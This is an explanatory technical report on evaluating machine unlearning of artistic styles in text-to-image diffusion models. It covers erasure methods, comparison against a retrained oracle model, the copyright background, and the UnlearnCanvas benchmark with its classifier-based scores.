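# Style-based evaluation of unlearning in text-to-image models: artistic styles as the thing to forget, and comparison with a model that never saw them

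## Image generators, unlearning and the model that never saw the data

A text-to-image diffusion model turns random noise into an image step by step, guided by a written prompt. Developers train these models on enormous collections of captioned pictures from the web, including copyrighted art and personal photographs. Machine unlearning tries to change a trained model so that it behaves as if some of those pictures had not been in its training data. Researchers often test unlearning methods on an artistic style. For example, they take a model that can draw a dog in Van Gogh's style, apply a method meant to remove that style, and check what the same prompt produces afterwards. In the strictest version, they also train a second model without any pictures in that style and check whether the two models behave alike.

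### Training a diffusion model

Each training step starts from one picture and its caption. The training program mixes the picture with random noise, sometimes a little and sometimes a lot, and feeds the mixture and the caption to a neural network, which has to output the noise. Kumari, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, write the mixture as

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

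where $x_0$ is the picture, $\epsilon$ is the noise, and $\alpha_t$ shrinks as the time step $t$ grows, until hardly any picture is left. The loss, which is the number that training pushes down, is the squared error of the network's guess:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)\|^2\,\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $c$ for the caption. The average runs over pictures, time steps and draws of noise.

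A network trained to predict noise makes the lowest error when it outputs the average noise compatible with its input, as Shi, Jin and colleagues explain in *ReTrack* (2026). It has to encode what pictures with similar captions tend to look like to get near that average. To make a new image, the software starts from pure noise, then repeatedly uses the network to estimate the noise and removes some of it. Stable Diffusion, the openly released model behind most style experiments, does all this on a compressed version of the picture and decodes the result into pixels at the end.

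The prompt enters the network through cross-attention layers. A text encoder converts the prompt into vectors, and two matrices in each cross-attention layer, $W_k$ and $W_v$, turn every vector into a "key" and a "value" (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, 2023). The match between a key and the half-finished image determines which regions a word affects, and the value determines what the word contributes there. The words "Van Gogh" therefore affect the picture through a fairly small set of weights, while much of the ability to draw swirls and thick paint depends on weights elsewhere in the network. An unlearning method can change either set of weights.

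The software also exaggerates the prompt's influence, using a technique called classifier-free guidance. The same network predicts the noise both with and without the prompt, and the software moves the no-prompt prediction towards, then past, the prediction for the prompt. One of the unlearning methods below applies this guidance in the opposite direction.

Few academic groups can afford to train such a model from random weights, so most start from a checkpoint, a saved set of weights such as Stable Diffusion 1.5. They then fine-tune it, training it further with the same loss on a smaller collection of their own. For *UnlearnCanvas*, a benchmark of pictures that combine styles with objects, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on their pictures before any unlearning. A model made this way starts with whatever Stable Diffusion learned about painters from the web,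 and fine-tuning adds to that knowledge but overwrites only some of it.

### The formal goal

Take a model trained on pictures in many styles and call it the full model. Someone asks its owner to take out one group of pictures, say everything in the Van Gogh style. That group is the forget set, and all the rest is the retain set. Applying an unlearning method to the full model gives the unlearned model. Training on the retain set alone gives the oracle model, which papers also call the retain-only, retrained or leave-one-group-out model. (Merchant and Levy (2026), in *Divergence Decoding*, a work mainly on language models, use "Target" for the full model and "Retrain" for the oracle.)

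Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, state the goal as $f_{\text{unlearn}}(x) \approx f_{\text{retain}}(x)$ for every input $x$. An image generator gives a different picture for every draw of noise, so for such a model the condition applies to whole distributions of images:

$$p_{\text{unlearned}}(x \mid c) \approx p_{\text{oracle}}(x \mid c) \quad \text{for every prompt } c$$

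The condition is difficult mostly because it covers every prompt. That includes prompts that name the forgotten style, prompts that describe swirling brushwork over a wheat field without mentioning the painter, and prompts for all the other styles and subjects, where side effects would show up. Cho and colleagues built a metric, FADE, to estimate the gap between the two distributions.

Unlearning can also go too far. Merchant and Levy give an example from finance, in which someone wants to know how a language model would have judged the economy before the 2008 crash. If the reasonable odds of a recession were 20 percent at the time, a model that gives lower odds has overshot, even if it has completely forgotten the crash. Similarly, an image generator that answers every Van Gogh prompt with grey static no longer reproduces his style, but a model that never saw his paintings would not produce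 static.

Experiments show what an oracle draws when prompted for something it never saw. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, retrained a small diffusion model without the airplane class of a standard photo dataset. Given the label "airplane", it drew unrelated images, but it still drew cars, birds, horses and trucks well. Cho and colleagues did the equivalent for style. Their oracles, trained on a retain set with no Van Gogh pictures, responded to Van Gogh prompts with a consistent but wrong style, heavy on brown and blue, with wavy patterns in the background. The style came out much the same when they repeated the training with different random seeds. This consistency matters because two training runs on identical data can yield models with noticeably different outputs, and "match the oracle" would be a much less precise goal if the oracles disagreed about Van Gogh. However, the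 evidence is a set of sample images for one painter, so the substitute may not be as stable for every missing style.

For large models, the oracle is usually unavailable. Stability AI tried to keep explicit images out of Stable Diffusion 2.0 by training it on a filtered version of a five-billion-image dataset, which took 150,000 GPU-hours, according to figures cited in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023). Repeating that for each artist who objects is impractical. This is why unlearning exists as a field, and why anyone who wants to compare against an oracle has to use a smaller collection, where a second training run is practical.

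### Removing data and stopping an output

The definition above concerns the influence of data. Much of the work on image generators instead aims to stop a model from drawing a named thing. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) call the first removal and the second suppression, and they give a good example of how the two differ.

CommonCanvas is a text-to-image model trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data contains no unlicensed copyrighted drawings of Mickey Mouse, so the model is an oracle for those drawings. It still draws a recognisable Mickey when prompted with "Mickey Mouse", because people post their holiday photographs from Disney World under open licences. Removing the drawings from the training data therefore doesn't suppress the character in the output. Suppression is also possible without removal.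 If a model were trained on every Disney cartoon, a working filter could block every picture of Mickey before it reached the user, but the model's weights would be unchanged. The filter itself would probably have to be trained on pictures of Mickey to recognise him.

Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose training data was filtered to remove explicit images, is a less clear-cut case. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues tested it and version 1.4 on 4,703 prompts chosen to provoke inappropriate images. A nudity detector flagged 796 pictures from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0. Filtering the data roughly halved the number of flagged pictures, but the counts don't show how much of the remainder comes from explicit images that the filter missed and how much from the model's ability to combine what it learned from innocent ones.

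Shi and colleagues distinguish concept unlearning from data unlearning. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues likewise wrote that their problem was "very different" from unlearning specific training data, since a style may come from a large and unknown part of that data. Other researchers combine the two. Zhang and colleagues define unlearning for diffusion models as preventing images of an undesired concept, and treat "concept erasing" as another name for it. Fan and colleagues call retraining the gold standard, but a page later set the goal for image generation as blocking unwanted content while preserving the quality of normal images, without mentioning a match to the retrained model.

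Mixing the terms causes problems in practice. A method built for suppression may suppress a style perfectly and still produce a model far from the oracle, and it's a little unfair to call that a failure unless the method was also claimed to achieve removal. Conversely, a test that only checks whether the named style has disappeared can't show that the influence of the pictures has gone.

### What the main methods do to a style

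The unlearning methods that recur in style benchmarks date from 2023 and 2024. They differ in which weights they change and in what the model generates instead when a prompt asks for the forgotten style. The second difference matters more when comparing them with an oracle that never saw the style.

Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD, from Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, needs only the name of the style. It keeps a frozen copy of the original model and takes two noise predictions from it for the same half-finished image: $\epsilon_{\text{style}}$, with the style's name as the prompt, and $\epsilon_{\text{none}}$, with no prompt. The new model then trains to output

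$$\epsilon_{\text{none}} - \eta\,(\epsilon_{\text{style}} - \epsilon_{\text{none}})$$

when the prompt names the style. This is guidance with the sign flipped: the bracket is the direction in which the words "Van Gogh" pull the image, and ESD goes the other way with strength $\eta$. For artists the authors tune only the cross-attention weights, so that the effect depends on the name appearing in the prompt. ESD has no chosen destination. Its authors report that the content of the picture survives and the artist's manner goes, whereas *All but One* (2023), which presents a competing method, describes a tendency to land on completely unrelated concepts.

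Concept Ablation, by Kumari and colleagues, specifies what the model should generate instead of the target, which ESD leaves open. The user names a broader substitute, called an anchor, and fine-tuning makes the model's noise prediction for the target prompt match its prediction for the anchor prompt. For a style, the anchor is plain painting, so a request for olive trees in the style of Van Gogh should yield an ordinary painting of olive trees.

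Unified Concept Editing, or UCE, also redirects the prompt to a substitute but skips the training. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues solve for new cross-attention matrices $W$ in a single calculation:

$$\min_W \sum_{i \in E} \|W c_i - W^{\text{old}} c_*\|^2 + \sum_{j \in P} \|W c_j - W^{\text{old}} c_j\|^2$$

The first sum maps each artist's name $c_i$ on the erase list $E$ to the output that the old matrices produced for a generic phrase $c_*$, such as "art". The second sum keeps the outputs for names on a preserve list $P$ as they were. The whole edit takes under a minute, and it could erase about 100 artists at once before the model's images in general began to get worse. With 500 artists erased, the images matched their prompts far less closely.

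SalUn, by Fan and colleagues, uses gradients to find the weights that matter most for the material to forget, and retrains only those. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, class it with Concept Ablation and UCE as a method that redirects the prompt to another concept. During unlearning, SalUn also trains on retained material to repair collateral damage.

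EraseDiff trains the model to denoise forgotten prompts incorrectly, without specifying a substitute concept. In Shi and colleagues' formulation, one part of its loss is ordinary training on the retain set. The other part trains the network to output fresh random noise, unrelated to the noise in the picture, whenever it receives a noisy picture from the forget set. The method balances the two parts so that each update improves both. Cheng and colleagues place ScissorHands in a family of methods that locate what the network holds about a concept and damp the associated internal activity, often in the cross-attention maps. ScissorHands then repairs the model on the remaining concepts. Like EraseDiff, it has no set replacement for the style prompt.

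None of these targets is based on what training on the retain set would have produced. "Painting" and "art" are sensible engineering choices, and the reverse of Van Gogh is a direction in the full model's own predictions. The oracle's brown-and-blue waves are a by-product of training on the other styles, so there is no particular reason to expect any of the methods to reproduce them. Cho and colleagues compared the images and found that, for Van Gogh prompts, ESD and EraseDiff produced pictures with a neutral or inconsistent style that looked little like the oracle's.

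Even when an edit specifies what should replace an erased concept, the model may not produce it. In *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) used older methods to erase 100 celebrities one after another, and found that a prompt for Tom Cruise could produce noise instead of the generic person the edit had specified.

Newer methods have overtaken this generation. Wu and colleagues' CEASE keeps successive UCE-style edits from interfering with one another. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) extends erasure to flow-matching models, a newer type of generator. MiM-MU, from Cheng and colleagues, makes the model respond to the forgotten prompt with what the original model draws when given no prompt. Shi and colleagues' ReTrack differs from these in starting from the data. Its full loss is mathematically equivalent to training on the retain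 set alone, so in principle it leads to the oracle. To make the calculation practical, ReTrack keeps only the few retained pictures nearest to each forgotten one and trains the model to denoise towards those.

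## Why artistic styles are chosen as the thing to forget

ESD, Concept Ablation and UCE all appeared in 2023, and all three were demonstrated on artists' styles. In January of that year, a group of artists had filed the first copyright class action against companies that make image generators. They complained, among other things, that users could ask for pictures "in the style" of a named artist. This made styles an obvious choice for researchers looking for something useful to remove. Styles are also convenient to experiment on.

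### What artists object to and what copyright covers

Many artists and writers sent complaints to the US government during a public consultation. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 1*, published in July 2024, quotes an anonymous artist who searched Google for the American artist Kelly McKernan in November 2023 and found that the top result was an AI-generated imitation of McKernan's style. Other commenters pointed out that time and labour had always limited human imitators, whereas a generator can produce practically unlimited imitations.

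The Office took the harm seriously but found that copyright law can do little about it, since copyright "does not protect artistic style as a separate element of a work". The Copyright Act protects a particular expression but not ideas, methods or concepts, and courts have generally treated style as unprotected too. In most cases, nobody can define an artist's style separately from a particular work. Google and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also argued that later artists need to be free to build on existing styles. However, the Office cites the legal scholar Benjamin Sobel, who argues that some of what people call style is copyrightable some of the time.

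An artist may still have a claim if a request for their style produces a picture that copies protected elements of a particular work, or if a company trained its model on their pictures. In a later report on AI training, the US Copyright Office wrote that stylistic imitation "may impact the creator's market" even when no output resembles a specific work. That would weaken a company's argument that its training was fair use. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, quotes the report in *US Copyright Office Releases Long-Awaited Report on Generative AI Training*, but notes that neither the controlling case law nor the text of the Copyright Act contains this reasoning.

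Some unlearning researchers assume much stronger protection for style. In *A Dataset and Benchmark for Copyright Infringement Unlearning from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2024) consulted artists and lawyers, concluded that a painter's unique style deserves legal protection, and called style "a form of copyright". This is defensible as a view of what the law should be, but it isn't how the Copyright Office describes American law.

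The artists' lawsuit, *Andersen v. Stability AI*, has moved away from style itself. According to Knowing Machines' *Andersen v. Stability AI*, the original complaint alleged infringement through works generated "in the style" of the artists. Judge William Orrick dismissed most of the claims against Stability AI in October 2023 but let the artists amend them. JIPEL, a New York University law journal, reports that in August 2024 Orrick found two theories plausible: that the model itself is an infringing copy, and that distributing it amounts to distributing the artists' works. Both depend on whether the model contains the protected works in some form, a question the judge left for summary judgment.

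That stage is still some way off. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) reports that on 28 September 2026 the judge moved the hearing to 29 September 2027. Orrick wrote, "I do not expect to grant any further continuances." The case has no trial date. Copyright claims remain against Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway, and Midjourney also faces claims under the Lanham Act, the federal law on trademarks and unfair competition.

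No American court has yet ruled in this case on whether an image model contains the works it learned from. If that question decides the case, blocking an artist's name in prompts would be a weak answer. Showing that a model behaves as if it had never seen the artist's pictures would be more relevant, though a judge might not accept that either.

### Why a style is easier to test than the alternatives

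A style has a short name, which an experimenter can use both in prompts and to tell the unlearning method what to remove. A style also applies to almost any subject. After removing Van Gogh's style, an experimenter can ask for a dog, a tower or a sandwich in that style and check whether the style is gone while the subject remains. If the training images have style labels, the experimenter can exclude a style from a second training run simply by dropping the images with that label.

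Nudity and violence matter more to most companies than artistic styles do, and for years they were the usual test of unlearning. Researchers relied on I2P, a set of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. Zhang and colleagues object that I2P has no ground truth and no objective criterion for separating safe images from unsafe ones. Training an oracle that never saw unsafe images would make the problem worse, because someone would have to sort the entire training set. Different decisions about whether medical illustrations or Renaissance nudes belong in the forget set would yield different oracles, with no obvious way to choose between them.

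Objects don't have this problem to the same degree, and early work relied on them heavily. Zhang and colleagues counted the targets in ten papers on unlearning methods. The papers tested between one and 31 objects each, but at most seven styles, and three tested no styles. None had measured numerically how removing a style affected everything else. The drawback of objects is that they rarely appear alone in ordinary training data. Removing every image of a car from a web collection would also remove most of its city streets, so a model trained on the remaining images would have seen few city streets as well.

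Real people are easy to name in a prompt, but Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Concept is More Than a Word* that "the first Black U.S. president" leads to Barack Obama without using his name. Broad categories of people are also hard to separate. Erasing "man" tends to damage "woman" because the model draws on the same faces and bodies for both. The paper's remedy is to describe the target with many prompts in varied contexts, which the researchers tested on celebrities, objects, cartoon characters, nudity and styles. Styles can also be described without a name, and "thick swirling brushstrokes" may bring back much of Van Gogh. Fictional characters add a further complication because a model can learn them from other people's photographs, as happened with Mickey Mouse in CommonCanvas.

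Single pictures are the closest match to copyright, which protects individual works. Ma and colleagues built their benchmark from single pictures. They collected about 1,500 paintings by 100 artists from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of art, as well as 200 portraits, 200 cartoon and animation characters, and 200 illustrations licensed from an anonymous artist. A captioning program turned each picture into a prompt, and Stable Diffusion generated new pictures from the prompts. Their metric compares each new picture with its original by combining a measure of content with a measure of style.

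This is a sensible way to look for copying, but a single picture is a poor target for comparison with an oracle. Unless the model has memorised it, retraining without one picture among thousands will probably change the model less than retraining with a different random seed. The effect of removing 400 pictures together is also generally not the sum of the effects of removing each one. In *GUDA*, a method for estimating which groups of training data influenced a generated picture, Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026) explain that this is because pictures affect a model through shared internal representations. They chose styles for their text-to-image experiments partly because they could retrain the model without each style in turn.

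### The trouble with real paintings

Zhang and colleagues tested whether WikiArt could support accurate scoring in a style benchmark, and the results were discouraging. WikiArt seems like a natural source for such a benchmark because it contains real works labeled with the artists' names.

Researchers fine-tuned two versions of Stable Diffusion on WikiArt and prompted each for "a painting in *artist* style", inserting the names of the artists in the collection. Then they trained an image classifier on the real paintings and used it to identify the style of each generated picture.

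| Pictures shown to the classifier | Share assigned to the right style |
|---|---|
| Real WikiArt paintings held back for testing | 85.4% |
| Images from the fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 56.7% |
| Images from the fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 41.2% |

Suppose an evaluator used this classifier to check whether a model had forgotten a style, and counted every picture not assigned to that style as a success. Before any unlearning, the version 2.0 model would score about 43 percent on average, and the version 1.5 model about 59 percent. A method that raised the score to 70 percent might have removed the style or only made the pictures a little worse.

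The accuracy figures don't show whether the generators imitated the artists badly or the classifier relies on details of real paintings that generated ones lack. Both probably contribute. Real artists are also hard to classify because one label can cover very different paintings. Van Gogh's dark early interiors carry the same label as his late wheat fields, which leaves the classifier few reliable features to learn.

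WikiArt also lacks labels for the objects in the paintings, a problem that better classifiers wouldn't solve. Artists have favourite subjects, so if a model draws worse ponds after someone erases Monet, there is no good way to tell from WikiArt alone whether the method damaged the model's ability to draw ponds or correctly removed the source of most of its ponds.

### How UnlearnCanvas separates style from subject

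Zhang and colleagues addressed this by creating their own stylised pictures. They started with 400 photographs from Pexels, a free stock-photo site, with 20 pictures of each of 20 kinds of object, including dogs, towers, jellyfish and sandwiches. They passed every photograph through 60 style filters from Fotor, a commercial image-editing service, which produced 24,000 stylised pictures, or 24,400 pictures with the originals. Every picture has an object label and a style label, which is "photo" for the originals. The training captions follow a fixed pattern, such as "An image of Dogs in Van Gogh style".

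The collection can be laid out as a grid with 60 rows for styles, 20 columns for objects, and 20 pictures in each cell. Removing a style takes out one row, which is 400 pictures. The dogs in that row still appear in the other 59 styles and in the original photographs, so a model trained without the row still has many pictures of dogs to learn from.

The grid also makes side effects easier to locate. If someone erases Van Gogh and then asks the model for a dog in the Cubism style, one classifier checks the style of the result and another checks the object. If the picture shows a recognisable dog but has lost the Cubist look, the method has damaged a neighbouring style, and if it shows a cat in the Cubism style, the damage is to the subject. Zhang and colleagues call the ability to keep other styles in-domain retainability and the ability to keep objects cross-domain retainability. They measure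 the two separately because a method may do well on one and badly on the other.

A balanced dataset also helps the style classifier. A classifier trained on WikiArt could learn to label any painting of a pond as a Monet. UnlearnCanvas applies every filter to the same 400 photographs, so the classifier can't infer the style from the subject and has to use colour, line and texture.

A classifier trained on UnlearnCanvas identified the style of 99.9 percent of held-out pictures, and of 98.8 percent of the pictures from a Stable Diffusion 1.5 model fine-tuned on the collection. The second figure is slightly inflated, because Zhang and colleagues saved several versions of the model during fine-tuning and kept the one whose pictures their classifiers recognised best. But the same base model scored only 41.2 percent on WikiArt, and that selection alone can't explain so large an improvement. So when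 the classifier doesn't recognise an unlearned model's picture as a Van Gogh, the unlearning method is the likely cause.

### The price of using filters

The Van Gogh images in UnlearnCanvas are stock photographs with a Fotor filter applied, and the filter treats every subject the same way, whether it is a sandwich or a horse. The filters are designed to change how a photograph looks while preserving its content, whereas a painter also decides what to paint, how to arrange it and what to distort. "Style" in UnlearnCanvas therefore means a fairly uniform surface treatment, which is much narrower than what an art historian, or an artist with a legal complaint, would mean by the word.

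The filters' names can also be misleading. Some filters are named after painters (Monet, Picasso), some after movements (Cubism, Fauvism, Surrealism) and some after materials (Crayon, Watercolor). Bricks, Crypto Punks, On Fire and Gorgeous Love are visual effects that aren't based on any artist or movement. Even when a name comes from art history, the pictures may look little like the art it refers to. For their experiments, Murata and colleagues replaced the names with short descriptions of how the filtered pictures look. They described a "Byzantine" picture as "crumpled paper", "monochromatic background" and "subdued", which doesn't fit the gilded icons of Byzantine art, and a "Dadaism" picture as polygonal, with warm tones.

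Using Fotor's filters instead of real artists' styles matters little when testing whether an unlearning method can remove a consistent visual pattern. A brick texture works as well as any other pattern, and Stable Diffusion is less likely to have learned Fotor's version of it from the web than to have learned Van Gogh's style. The filters are a problem when someone uses the results to predict how unlearning would affect a real artist's work, which is more varied and would probably be harder to isolate.

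Leaving out a style also fits poorly with the complaints that made style a popular target. When an UnlearnCanvas experiment leaves out a style, the retain set still contains every photograph in 60 other versions, so only the stylistic treatment is missing. An artist who wanted their pictures out of a model would be asking for the removal of whole works, including the compositions and any recurring characters. UnlearnCanvas isolates style, the part that the Copyright Office says copyright doesn't protect.

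### Artists, movements, filters and the problem of overlap

Comparisons between groups usually start from the assumption that each training picture belongs to exactly one of them. Murata and colleagues write the training set as

$$\mathcal{D} = \bigcup_{k=1}^{N} \mathcal{D}_k, \qquad \mathcal{D}_j \cap \mathcal{D}_k = \varnothing \ \text{ for } j \neq k$$

where $\mathcal{D}_k$ is the $k$-th group. How realistic this is depends on what one means by a style.

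With filters, the assumption holds by construction because each file came out of one filter, but the styles can still look alike. Murata and colleagues describe both Blue Blooming and Cold Warm as having a "watercolor effect", and both Abstractionism and Blossom Season as having impasto (thickly applied paint). UnlearnCanvas also has separate groups for Monet and Impressionism, and for Sketch, Artist Sketch and Pencil Drawing. An oracle trained without the Monet filter was still trained on the Impressionism one, so it may well produce something similar when asked for Monet. That would be correct behaviour for an oracle, even if a casual viewer mistook it for a failure to forget.

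Grouping by artist also gives clearly separated lists of files, because most paintings have one author. But a model can learn an artist's style from pictures other than the artist's own works. A web collection contains copies, posters, photographs of gallery walls and the work of imitators, often with the artist's name in the caption. Removing every painting by Van Gogh would leave these in the retain set, so it would still contain many examples of his style even though it shared no files with the forget set.

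Movements break the assumption because they overlap with artists. A Monet painting belongs both to Monet and to Impressionism, while Picasso painted Cubist pictures and many that were not. This overlap doesn't prevent a single removal, which needs only one list of pictures to forget. It becomes a problem when comparing the influence of several groups on one generated picture. Removing Impressionism would also remove Monet, so both groups would get credit for the influence of the same Monet paintings.

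Murata and colleagues leave overlapping groups to future work, but they did test the effect of slightly wrong labels. In CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, they moved 250 of the 5,000 pictures in each class into other classes, then retrained the models and repeated their analysis. With the original labels, the most influential class according to their method matched the result from the retrained models for 72.7 percent of generated pictures. With the wrong labels, the match rate fell to 67.3 percent, and the rates for three competing methods fell by between about three and six percentage points.

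That is reassuring about clerical errors, but we can infer less from it about Monet and Impressionism, because each misplaced picture still belonged to only one group and the researchers chose the pictures at random. Overlap between an artist and a movement isn't random, and a Monet landscape in both groups is likely to be one of the pictures from which a model learns most about either.

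## Scoring style removal with a classifier

Researchers can use the style and object labels in UnlearnCanvas to train a classifier that labels new images the same way. This makes it practical to test dozens of styles with thousands of generated images each. Many unlearning papers report the resulting percentages, which are easy to misread.

### The UnlearnCanvas procedure

Zhang and colleagues first fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.5 on all the styles for 20,000 steps to produce the full model. They also train two image classifiers, one for styles and one for objects. For each, they fine-tune a vision transformer, a common kind of image-recognition network, on nine-tenths of the collection and test it on the rest. Each classifier always outputs one of the labels it learned.

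Next, the researchers apply an unlearning method to the full model to remove one style, say Van Gogh, and generate images from three kinds of prompt. Some prompts name the forgotten style ("An image of Dogs in Van Gogh style"), some name other styles, and some test whether the model can still draw the 20 objects. They repeat this for 50 of the 60 styles and average the results, reserving the other ten for future work.

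Unlearning accuracy (UA) comes from the prompts that name the forgotten style:

$$\text{UA} = 1 - \frac{\text{images still classified as the forgotten style}}{\text{images prompted with the forgotten style}}$$

In-domain retain accuracy (IRA) is the share of images prompted with other styles that the style classifier labels correctly. Cross-domain retain accuracy (CRA) is the share of images in which the object classifier finds the right object. Higher is better for all three.

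Suppose an evaluator removes Van Gogh's style from a model and generates 1,000 images from prompts that name him. The style classifier labels 20 of them "Van Gogh", so UA is 98 percent. The classifier correctly labels 3,969 of 4,900 images generated in the other 49 styles, so IRA is 81 percent. The object classifier recognises the subject in 1,880 of 2,000 images, so CRA is 94 percent. With 1,000 images, chance could move UA by almost a point in either direction, so a lead of a few tenths of a point on one style could be due to chance.

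The fourth measure, Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), concerns image quality. It uses an image-recognition network called Inception to turn each picture into a list of numbers, then compares the generated pictures with a reference set:

$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here $\mu_r$ and $\Sigma_r$ are the mean and covariance of those numbers for the reference pictures, and $\mu_g$ and $\Sigma_g$ are the same for the generated ones. A lower FID is better. FID describes a whole set of images, so you can't use it to tell which ones went wrong.

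### Nine methods in 2024

Zhang and colleagues tested nine methods, including three that this report has not yet described. Forget-Me-Not weakens the model's cross-attention to the style's name. SEOT suppresses the style in the encoded prompt without changing the model's weights. SPM attaches a small add-on to the model that acts only when a prompt is close enough to the erased concept.

| Method | UA | IRA | CRA |
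|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 98.6% | 81.0% | 94.0% |
| UCE | 98.4% | 60.2% | 47.7% |
| ScissorHands | 95.8% | 80.4% | 43.3% |
| EraseDiff | 92.4% | 73.9% | 98.9% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 88.5% | 56.8% | 46.6% |
| SalUn | 86.3% | 90.4% | 95.1% |
| SPM | 60.9% | 92.4% | 84.3% |
| Concept Ablation | 60.8% | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| SEOT | 56.9% | 94.7% | 84.3% |

ESD and UCE are tied on unlearning accuracy (UA), but the model draws the right object 94 percent of the time after ESD removes a style and less than half the time after UCE does.

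The paper doesn't isolate the cause, but UCE may have changed the model's response to words that all the prompts share. UCE's edit affects every prompt, and Zhang and colleagues gave it a substitute sentence of nearly the same form as the training captions. UCE did much less damage in its developers' own tests, so the 2024 score may apply only to UCE as configured for this benchmark.

Concept Ablation, by contrast, barely affects the other styles, but the classifier still finds the forgotten style in 39 percent of the images that should have lost it. The full model would have a UA of only about 1 percent, so Concept Ablation clearly removes some of the style, but not enough. Most of these methods have settings, such as the learning rate or the number of training steps, that control how strongly they change the model. Stronger settings would probably raise Concept Ablation's UA and lower its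 IRA. Zhang and colleagues searched for good settings for SalUn and Forget-Me-Not, but mostly kept the developers' recommended ones for ESD and SPM. Each row of the table therefore shows a method at one choice of settings, and a different choice could reorder methods with similar scores.

Zhang and colleagues also conclude that objects are harder to retain than other styles when a method removes a style. That holds for six of the nine methods. ESD, SalUn and EraseDiff retain objects better than other styles, EraseDiff by 25 points, so the pattern looks more like a property of particular methods than a general rule.

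The FID scores range from 54 for Concept Ablation to 182 for UCE. Zhang and colleagues averaged them over both style and object removals, so they only roughly indicate how removing a style affects image quality.

### Scores in 2026

The best methods have since come close to the maximum. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) introduces a method called SAEParate and reports the strongest result on the full set of 50 styles. It uses the same fine-tuned model and classifiers as the 2024 tests, so the results can be compared directly. Its table also includes the related methods SAeUron and SAEmnesia. Cheng and colleagues tested MiM-MU on the same 50 styles.

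*Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) used only ten styles, with 5,000 generated images for each. It changed how four existing methods (ESD, ACE, EAP and RECELER) pick their training examples. Some draws of the starting noise bring out a style more strongly than others, so the technique generates images from 20 draws, scores how strongly each image shows the style, and trains on the four highest-scoring ones.

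| Method | Styles tested | UA | IRA | CRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAEParate | 50 | 99.6% | 99.2% | 98.3% |
| SAEmnesia | 50 | 96.6% | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| SAeUron | 50 | 95.8% | 99.1% | 99.4% |
| MiM-MU | 50 | 80.1% | 94.0% | 93.2% |
| ACE with noise selection | 10 | 100.0% | 99.2% | 97.9% |
| RECELER with noise selection | 10 | 100.0% | 86.5% | 96.8% |
| EAP with noise selection | 10 | 99.3% | 85.1% | 90.8% |
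| ESD with noise selection | 10 | 96.1% | 83.8% | 87.8% |

SAEParate has almost no room left to improve, since its IRA of 99.2 percent is already slightly above the full model's 98.8 percent. However, it leaves the generator's weights unchanged. It trains a separate network, a sparse autoencoder, to break the generator's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. To suppress a style, it finds the feature most closely tied to that style and multiplies it by −0.1 during image generation. Switching off the autoencoder restores the full model, so the style is suppressed but not removed. Even so, SAEParate beats every 2024 method on UA and IRA.

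The autoencoder also learns from prompts that name the benchmark's styles, which gives SAEParate an advantage in suppressing them. But the paper reports gains on unseen styles after training the autoencoder on only half of the benchmark's styles.

MiM-MU looks mediocre by UA but has the lowest FID in its comparison, at 49.1 against 61.1 for SalUn. Cheng and colleagues designed it to disturb the model as little as possible, and it uses no retained pictures to repair damage afterwards. Whether its lower FID is preferable to SalUn's higher UA depends on how much a user minds occasional pictures in the style that was meant to be forgotten.

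Komaei Koma and colleagues report that EAP with noise selection reached 100 percent UA on six of the ten styles, but ACE and RECELER had already reached 100 percent on all ten without noise selection. For those two, the reported benefit is better retention, which RECELER needs. With noise selection, RECELER erases the Cartoon style perfectly but has an IRA of only 75 percent, so about a quarter of the images in other styles come out wrong.

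The gains for individual styles are oddly uniform. For EAP, noise selection raises IRA by 2.12 points on nine of the ten styles and by 2.16 on the tenth. It raises CRA by 2.81 points on nine styles and by 2.80 on the tenth. Separate unlearning runs on ten different styles would normally vary far more. Until someone reproduces the results, it is safer to rely on the broad pattern than on the size of the gains.

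ESD was tested in both 2024 and 2026, so its scores can be compared across set-ups. Zhang and colleagues measured a UA of 98.6 percent and a CRA of 94.0 percent. Komaei Koma and colleagues, who give Stable Diffusion 1.4 as their base model and tested fewer styles, measured 95.5 and 85.0 percent for unmodified ESD. A new method that beats an old score by five points in a different set-up may therefore not be better.

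### Checking the set-up before comparing

Two scores on the same benchmark aren't necessarily comparable. *Compositional Concepts Erasing* (2026) reports results on UnlearnCanvas, but it removes six domains by default and uses its own measures of retention, so its numbers can't go into the tables above. Cheng and colleagues describe UA in their text as the share of images classified as the erased concept, the reverse of the usual definition, but their figures follow the usual one.

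It also matters whether a classifier helped train the method or only graded it. Komaei Koma and colleagues use CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a piece of text, to select the noise draws during training, and the UnlearnCanvas classifiers to score the results. Separating the two is good practice, because a method trained and graded with CLIP could learn to score well on CLIP without removing the style.

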